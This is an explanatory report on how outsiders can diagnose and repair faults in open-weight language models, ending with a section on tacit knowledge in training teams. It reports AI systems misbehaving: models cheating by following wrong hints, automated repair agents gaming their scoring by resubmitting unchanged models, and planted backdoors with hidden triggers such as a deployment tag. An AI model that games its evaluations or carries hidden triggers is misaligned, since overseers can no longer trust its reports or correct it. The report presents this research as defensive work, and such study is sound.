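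*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also argues that these effects don't require contamination and depend on how well the model's existing abilities suit the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Outsiders have established that Qwen2.5-Math memorized much of MATH-500 and had a useful coding habit, but not how much each contributed to the 21.4 points. Alibaba could test this by searching its data for the problems, removing them and retraining. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's data themselves. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of three post-training datasets for overlap with benchmarks.

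The dispute is a reason to be cautious about blaming a fault on the last stage of training. A behavior can become much more common during reinforcement learning even if the rewards didn't favor it. If a developer had released only the trained Qwen model, an operator who saw Python in 95% of its answers would probably have guessed that the reward favored code.

Kane and colleagues studied false claims by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to have run code. These claims could have come from the same sort of data that taught Qwen2.5-Math to invent the output of its programs, from a reward for confident answers, or from demonstrations by a model that did have a code tool.

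### Political censorship

Chinese open-weight models often either refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the government's position. This behavior is easy to notice but hard to describe fully, because no outsider has the list of forbidden subjects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem of finding them. An operator can automate the search by prefilling the start of a reply in which the model lists subjects it should avoid, asking the model about each one, and using the subjects it refuses to discuss to generate more candidates.

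Running the downloaded weights also shows whether the model or a separate filter does the censoring, which users of a company's app can't determine. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the time, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). When it refused, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes after a remark that the group was sensitive, but its answer was a single sentence declining to help. This setup had no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

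*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across the 99 topics that Chinese censors had most often removed articles about. For nearly all of them, R1's reasoning contained more keywords from the topic than its answer did. Reasoning tends to repeat the question, so some difference would be normal on any subject. The useful measure is how much larger the difference is for sensitive topics.

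Researchers have also had some success locating the censorship. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) looks for the vectors in a model's activations that control it, and Jiralerspong and Bricken got Qwen to discuss Tiananmen by turning down a single feature. Getting these results takes only the weights and suitable prompts. Activation-matched fine-tuning worked less well on censorship, where it gave its weakest results.

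The general reason for this behavior is easier to guess than for most faults. CrowdStrike points out that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek and Alibaba probably intended much of it. How they produced it is harder to guess. They could have written example refusals for the models to imitate, penalized certain answers in reinforcement learning, filtered the pretraining text, or trained on the output of an older model that was already censored.

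*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 tends to censor and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4% of them, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own post-training. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the researchers selected prompts that R1 tends to refuse. A fair test would also include prompts selected for V3's refusals, or a list of subjects chosen independently of both models.

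### Insecure code on sensitive subjects

CrowdStrike's main finding was that the code R1 did write was less secure when the system prompt mentioned certain political subjects, even though these had nothing to do with the task. Without such a mention, 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt described the user as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. In one example, R1 wrote a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet and described it as following PayPal's best practices, but the program had passwords or keys written into the code and wasn't valid PHP.

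The company tested 121 versions of the system prompt on 50 coding tasks, with five attempts at each, and used a language model to judge the results. A person checked 85 of the judgments, and the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. The test produced 30,250 responses, but only 250 for each version of the prompt. The Tibet figure therefore amounts to 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. Two groups of 250 would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time by chance, so 120 comparisons would probably produce a few such differences even if the wording had no effect. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to resemble one another, which makes chance differences larger.

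CrowdStrike reports that several versions had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong stood out. A pattern that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The company says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party's values also taught it to associate these names with bad things, and that the association spread to the code it writes, as in emergent misalignment. Other explanations fit too. R1 might do careless work when it comes close to refusing, or focus its reasoning on the politics and give less attention to security.

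An operator could distinguish between some of these explanations with the weights alone. They could find the direction that controls refusals, subtract it while R1 writes code for a user in Tibet, and check whether the code becomes as secure as usual. If it does, that would support the near-refusal explanation. Running the same tasks on V3 would show whether the problem predates R1's own post-training. Neither experiment would show which training examples or rewards caused the problem.

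CrowdStrike found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses, showed largely the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. Unless the original Llama also has these biases, training on R1's responses must have been enough to pass them on. Researchers can check by testing the original, since Meta has published its weights.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of CrowdStrike's experiment, although anyone who can run R1 could attempt one. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds no independent evidence. It predates CrowdStrike's full report by two months and describes an earlier account of the same experiment.

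### A fault traced in a fully open model

Outsiders can learn much more when a developer publishes its records. In 2026 Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigated a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor, but complied if the request ended with an instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The Allen Institute for AI had published the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. The earlier checkpoint usually refused such requests with or without the added instruction, so the fault had entered during preference tuning.

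Goodfire then searched the 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers used at that stage. The search compares two differences, both computed from the earlier checkpoint's activations h:

b = average of [h(later model's reply) − h(earlier model's reply)]

d(i) = h(accepted answer i) − h(rejected answer i)

score(i) = cosine similarity of b and d(i)

The vector b describes how the model's replies to the problem requests changed, and d(i) describes the change that pair i encouraged. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

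To test whether these pairs caused the fault, Goodfire removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference tuning from the earlier checkpoint. Harmful replies to a separate set of prompts fell by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The answers came from 20 language models, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced harmful replies by 84%.

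The next table compares this investigation with the three above on the six tasks of diagnosis.

| Behavior | Noticed and described | Located in the model | Cause in training | Repaired and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's gains from random rewards | Yes | Partly, in a few layers | Disputed | Shortcut suppressed in experiments |
| Censorship in DeepSeek and Qwen | Yes, though no list is complete | Yes, in part | Probably deliberate, but stage and data unknown | Weakened by steering |
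| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | By one company | No | Unknown | Not attempted |
| OLMo 2's harmful compliance | Yes | A direction that induces it | Preference data, confirmed by retraining | Reduced by 63–84% and tested on new prompts |

An operator with only the final OLMo 2 model could still have discovered that formatting instructions weaken its refusals, and could have built a steering vector from its refusals and harmful replies. But they would have had no earlier model to check for when the fault appeared, and no preference pairs to score. The fault itself hardly suggests mislabeled preferences, and the operator might equally have blamed too much training on following instructions exactly.

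Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found this problem in another release as well. Preference tuning on Dolci, the newer dataset behind Olmo 3, improved models in general but made them less resistant to some harmful requests. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations for this work, in addition to a finished model.

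Even complete records don't guarantee an answer. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, for finding the examples behind broad behaviors that OLMo learned in supervised fine-tuning. Removing the examples these methods identified often changed the behavior less than removing random ones. OLMo 2's fault may have been unusually easy to trace because thousands of pairs rewarded nearly the same thing. A broad behavior could instead depend on small contributions from much of the dataset, in which case no subset would be the cause in any useful sense.

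## Repairing behavior without the original training pipeline

Goodfire repaired OLMo 2 by removing the preference pairs that rewarded harmful compliance and repeating that stage of training. An operator with only the weights has neither the preference pairs nor an earlier checkpoint, so they have to change whatever inside the finished model still produces the behavior. A repair that removes this underlying tendency should hold up under new prompts and further training. If the repair only suppresses the symptom, it can do just as well in ordinary tests, but the fault may return in an untested context.

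Suppressing a behavior is sometimes enough, such as when a customer-service model keeps mentioning goblins. But it matters a great deal whether a backdoor is gone or only dormant, because a dormant one could still be triggered.

### Repairs that need no training

An instruction in the system prompt takes a minute to write and changes no weights. OpenAI used one in Codex to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning creatures. Such an instruction has no effect when the same weights are run without it, and users may be able to persuade the model to ignore it.

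An instruction can also trigger the behavior it forbids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies. Under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models did so at substantial rates. An operator who doesn't know which prompts the developer used in training can't rule this out in advance, so even a plain prohibition needs testing.

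Steering also leaves the weights unchanged. It requires labeled examples of the fault or a feature that someone has already linked to it. Steering that is weak enough to keep the text coherent may also be too weak to stop the behavior.

To make the change permanent, the operator can edit the weights. Suppose the fault depends on a direction u in the residual stream, with length 1. The operator replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream with

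W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

The new matrix produces y − (u · y)u where the old one produced y, so its output has no component along u. The edit takes minutes once the operator has found u, but it fails if useful behavior also depends on u. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal, so an operator who deletes that direction to stop needless refusals will probably lose the necessary ones too.

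### Training on corrected behavior

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts that trigger the misbehavior, each paired with a good reply. It makes the good replies more likely, but it doesn't target the bad ones directly, and the model may still produce them on prompts unlike those in the training set.

Preference training uses the bad replies as well, which the operator can collect by running the model. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

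loss = −log σ( β · log[π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β · log[π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] )

where

- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x.
- π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how much a given shift in probability counts.

The loss falls as the model makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one than it was before this training. The method can go wrong if the replies also differ in some other way. For example, if the honest replies are shorter, the model may just learn to be brief.

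Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies, but the operator has to supply prompts and build a reward. A program can check the answers if the model cheats on tests, but if it flatters users, another model has to judge the replies. The repaired model may then learn to write replies that the judge scores highly but that still flatter. Training also needs attempts that earn different rewards. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so if the model misbehaves in every attempt and they all earn the same reward, that prompt provides no training signal.

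*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on a planted fault. The researchers trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, then tried to undo this with 1,000 other questions. In the table, "follows hint" is the percentage of questions answered correctly without the hint on which the model switched to the hinted wrong answer when given the hint. Accuracy is for questions without hints.

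| Repair | gpt-oss-20b follows hint | gpt-oss-20b accuracy | Qwen3-4B follows hint | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the fault | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Faulty model, no repair | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
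| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the cheating examples, broke Qwen3-4B even though it appeared to fix the cheating. The model then got under 1% of the hinted questions right. Reinforcement learning alone also severely damaged Qwen3-4B. A short round of fine-tuning beforehand prevented most of the damage, apparently because it gave reinforcement learning some honest attempts to reward.

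PEARL, the team's own method, builds on earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that starts to misbehave tends to continue. The operator saves misbehaving replies from the faulty model, cuts each at a random point, and has the model continue both from the cut replies and from the prompts alone. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that recover. The operator can supply everything the method needs if they know some prompts that trigger the misbehavior.

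To see how long the repairs last, He and colleagues trained the repaired models further. After 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed hints rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model repaired with supervised fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one repaired with PEARL. After 2,000 new examples of cheating, the rates were 35.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning withstood the 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did, perhaps because its training data targeted the hints directly.

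The gap between supervised fine-tuning and PEARL was wider for misbehavior that didn't depend on a cue. The team trained gpt-oss-20b on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, then repaired it with 500 general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% throughout.

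### How a repair erodes other behavior

The developer's training mixed many kinds of examples, and a repair usually uses only a few. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows how this can cause forgetting in a very simple model that produces an old behavior with probability b and a new one otherwise. If the training data contain only the new behavior, the optimum for supervised fine-tuning is b = 0, even though the old behavior was correct. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behavior, the optimum is b = λ. A real repair may stop well before reaching the optimum, but training still moves the model toward it.

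*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) recounts findings that fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety training, even when the data is entirely benign, and that agents fine-tuned for coding or web navigation refused fewer harmful instructions. Someone who fine-tunes a model to repair its arithmetic should therefore retest its refusals as well.

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning with this penalty maximizes

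average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], over replies y that the new model writes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to replies that were unlikely under the original.

Penalizing a model for departing from the original during repair also helps preserve the fault, because the only original an operator has is the faulty one. Suppose it flatters in 90% of its replies to some prompt, and the reward is 1 for a plain reply and 0 for a flattering one. The best compromise between the reward and a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the repaired model still flatters 77% of the time. With β = 0.2, it flatters 6% of the time, but the weaker penalty also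 gives less protection to the model's other behavior. An operator can get around this by applying a strong penalty on unrelated prompts and a weak one where the fault occurs.

The divergence also predicts forgetting fairly well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new tasks but weakened older abilities. Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss, even without an explicit penalty on divergence, because it trains on replies the model already gives and so tends to stay close to the original. The divergence on the new task's prompts accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement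 learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's behavior.

Other results are more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and lost performance was 0.52, which would explain only about 27% of the variation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations from a Qwen model did broader damage to a Gemma model than to another Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat its reinforcement-learning counterparts on one science benchmark.

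It therefore matters who writes the corrected answers. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that using a stronger model's answers can reduce the repaired model's other abilities. They studied a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on Claude's responses to make it less prone to self-interested misbehavior. The training had also lowered its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Mixing ordinary requests that Qwen3-32B had answered itself into the training data recovered most of the loss and kept the improved behavior. Using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not recover the score. When the team added Qwen's own answers only after the training on Claude's responses, the score recovered but the improved behavior eroded.

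An operator can produce this kind of data without any developer records. But if the model flatters everyone, its own answers will contain flattery, so the operator has to filter them.

### Using the unmodified model as a teacher

On-policy distillation protects old behavior more actively. The repaired model, or student, writes a reply, and the unmodified model, or teacher, scores every token of it:

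penalty = log π(student)(token | text so far) − log π(teacher)(token | text so far)

Training lowers the student's average KL divergence from the teacher, measured on text the student generates. Training therefore corrects the student in the situations it reaches, including those that follow the student's own mistakes.

In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab describes a test in which it tried to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of the company's internal documents. Like the operator, the company lacked the model's pretraining data, so it mixed in replies that Qwen3-8B had written to public chat prompts. It then ran on-policy distillation on those prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

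| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mixture of documents and chat data fully preserved instruction following. Even fine-tuning Qwen3-32B only on its own replies made its instruction following worse. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the model drifts because each batch differs slightly from its average behavior, and that the fixed replies then no longer match what it would write. In distillation, the student writes new text at every step while the teacher stays the same, which corrects the drift.

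*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives compatible "thinking patterns" in student and teacher as a condition for success, and two versions of one model should usually meet it. But this teacher also has the fault, so distillation could bring it back. The operator can leave the subject of a narrow fault out of the distillation prompts, but if the model flatters everyone, almost any prompt could restore the flattery. The Thinking Machines experiment doesn't settle how serious this risk is, because it involved preserving new knowledge, not repairing a fault. The result from de la Fuente and Conmy is a warning, because ordinary training on a model's own answers wore away a deliberately added behavior. The operator should measure the fault again after distillation.

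For some faults, the operator can give the teacher a different prompt from the student's. Suppose a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. The student gets the question with the opinion, and the teacher scores the student's reply as if the user had asked only the question. The unmodified model can then teach the correct behavior, because nothing in its prompt triggers the fault. This works only if the fault depends on something the operator can remove.

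### Automated repair of ten known failures

AI agents can now search for a repair. An early agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak by fine-tuning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests the approach on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

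For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. They read the literature, wrote training programs and received scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions. Each program could train the model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip and could not copy answers from a stronger model. An operator who has only a model's weights could afford the same setup.

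The top-scoring method for each failure also improved scores on another benchmark that the team had withheld from the agents. The methods that the team retested on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large kept their gains. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because they could test roughly 150 methods per failure, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

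A perfect benchmark score would also not guarantee that a model is honest. In open-ended conversations with an auditing agent, the winning method lowered the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7, where 10 is the worst. The prompt injection score fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference training. Reinforcement learning was rare because 30 minutes is too short for it. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs, and 63% took steps to protect the model's existing abilities, such as adding a KL penalty or ordinary examples. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction.

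Chen and colleagues tested which training methods helped agents reduce sycophancy. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, with any data they could make, closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing a KL term that kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The best unrestricted method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the model to imitate that copy, which is another way to avoid learning from a faulty teacher. Each condition was run once, on one small model.

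Repairing each of the ten failures lowered instruction-following scores, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and repairing reward hacking also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. The automatic check passed these methods because it used only 200 to 300 questions per ability and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. In a separate run on a 32-billion-weight model, the team also tested for needless refusals. Of the 73 methods the team rejected, 69 had made the model refuse more harmless requests, including every method that scored higher than the eventual winner.

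For each of the ten failures, the agents began with a definition and benchmarks that measured it, and the team had chosen models that clearly showed it. The study is therefore good evidence that repairing a known fault is becoming easy, but it didn't test whether agents can notice or describe a new one. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a limitation, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimize.

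The one test on a frontier model gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten known failures.

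### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, an AI search company, made a repair of this kind to a very large model in 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to stop censoring political subjects and released the new weights as R1 1776. According to eWeek, experts identified about 300 subjects that R1 might censor, and Perplexity collected prompts that drew out censored answers. It then used Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software to train the model to answer more openly. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model restated China's claim to the island, while the new version analyzed the financial risks, including a possible Chinese export ban.

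Perplexity needed a good description of the censorship, which outsiders could assemble by questioning the model. It didn't need to know how DeepSeek had produced the behavior. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and judge models looked for evasive or sanitized answers. The company also checked the model's mathematics and reasoning.

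Perplexity chose the subjects for both the training and the test, so both could have missed a subject that wasn't on its list. The test also measured only evasion, so it could not show whether R1 1776 still writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet, as CrowdStrike found the original R1 did. Anyone could run CrowdStrike's tasks on both versions. If R1 1776 wrote secure code for Tibetan users, that would suggest that the insecure code and the refusals had a common source in the model.

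### Faults that survive a repair

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code causes broad misbehavior, an effect that makes repair harder. A narrow repair could affect behavior beyond its subject if the new training examples contain a flaw. A repair can also confine broad misbehavior to a narrow context instead of removing it.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original code training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. That is still low, and the repair largely achieved what an operator would want.

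The effect was far larger when the team mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% with the Python prompt. Real post-training also mixes good and bad examples, so a frontier model could already have a fault that appears only in a context the operator doesn't know about.

Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors with unknown triggers can be removed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that some planted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a less direct repair on Qwen3-8B. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained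 the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor.

Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead, or the original backdoor weakened or persisted. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. With a version of the method that taught the model to complete the user's task, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points.

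This is encouraging because the defender didn't need to know the trigger or the malicious action. But the team made all the backdoors in much the same way and trained the model to write a phrase acknowledging each trigger, so these backdoors may overlap more inside the model than a real attacker's would overlap with a defender's. Backdoors were also harder to erase when the team planted several together, up to four, and Huang and colleagues mention other work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. A repaired model's output was normal, but the J-lens still showed tokens related to the old trigger among the top candidates in some layers.

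### Checking a repair without the developer's tests

A developer can rerun all its pre-release tests and the conversations that users complained about. An operator with only the weights has to write new tests, and will probably base them on the same diagnosis as the repair. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this danger in AI-run safety research, where unnoticed errors can leave people confident in a failed repair.

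Chen and colleagues found that a single test can be misleading. Agents that optimized a model against only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, they closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. An operator should therefore keep several differently built tests out of the repair process, including some with prompts that resemble the situation in which the fault first appeared. If agents do the repair, a separate program should do the scoring. In the same study, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

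The tests also have to be large enough. The operator would need about 3,600 questions to detect a 3-point drop in an ability by the rule Chen and colleagues used, with accuracy near 70%. For a fault that appears in 0.41% of replies, they would need about 730 replies, all from the context that triggers it, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The operator can also test the repair with further training, by fine-tuning one copy of the repaired model on a small amount of the bad behavior, as He and colleagues did, and another copy on harmless data, then watching how quickly the fault returns. A fast return suggests that the repair was shallow but doesn't prove it, because a model that never had the fault would also learn it to some extent, and the operator may have no such model for comparison.

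Activation-matched fine-tuning can suggest where to look for a surviving backdoor, but it doesn't necessarily produce a working trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for a backdoor that responds to a deployment tag, but none of them triggered the backdoor. An operator who tested a repair with only those prompts would see normal replies whether or not the repair had worked.

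It is therefore worth keeping the unrepaired model and running every test on it too. A test that misses the fault in the original model gives no evidence about whether the repair worked. If nobody has found a backdoor's trigger, both versions will pass, and the operator cannot tell a successful repair from one that did nothing.

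## What training teams know and do not write down

An operator who cannot tell whether a repair removed a backdoor might learn more from an hour with someone who helped train the model. That person may remember that a run failed in March and restarted on different data, or that a scoring program accepted wrong answers for a week. They may also have unwritten skills, such as judging from the shape of a loss curve whether a run will recover, which are harder to put into words than these memories but easier to replace.

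### Lasers that nobody could build from papers

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, observing that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to state the rule. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a later definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge tacit if nobody has formulated it explicitly, and perhaps nobody can, so that documents and computer files alone cannot fully transfer it.

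*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study of unwritten technical knowledge. It concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970, when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later five in North America. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges.

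Even a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One of them had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to machine, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

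Some of the missing knowledge, however, was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other researchers answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A franker article might have been enough, and one eventually appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory using it first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins's study ended before anyone knew whether the American laboratory's laser would work.

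People could also invent the laser independently. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Collins accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything, so the study shows that copying it from written descriptions is hard, not that the knowledge can only pass from person to person.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in which Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay, and also discusses how scientists come to trust one another's results.

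### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to train, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

Their evidence includes the first designers' misjudgment of how hard the work would be. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

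*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier an account of the plutonium bomb, including a detailed diagram, in June 1945. The Soviet Union didn't test its version until August 1949. This delay is weak evidence that building the bomb required tacit knowledge, because the country also had to build the reactors and produce the plutonium.

The main objection is that several countries have since built nuclear weapons, largely through their own experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect such reinvention, so this is compatible with their argument, but it shows that "uninvented" is an overstatement. It also helped the later builders to know that a bomb was possible. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs besides tacit knowledge, including fissile material, computing power, money and somewhere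 to test. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses the idea more cautiously, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

Losing the experts therefore seems to make a technology slower and more expensive to rebuild, but seldom impossible. Model training should be easier to rebuild than either of these, because much of it is software that an engineer can copy exactly. A laser builder had to make new electrodes from a drawing.

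### What training teams have published

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, together with the engineers' logbook. Few companies have published such a candid record of a large training run, though the methods it describes are now old. The training took about two months on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times. When the loss began to diverge, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer partway through, but progress stalled and they switched back.

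Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the company chose the data, architecture and settings for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and what went wrong. After about a trillion tokens, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor at the same stage. The cause was a bug in the code that splits the weights across chips, which gave every chip the same random seed. The team fixed it and restarted training from the beginning. SmolLM3's final weights come only from the second run, so nobody could discover the first run from them.

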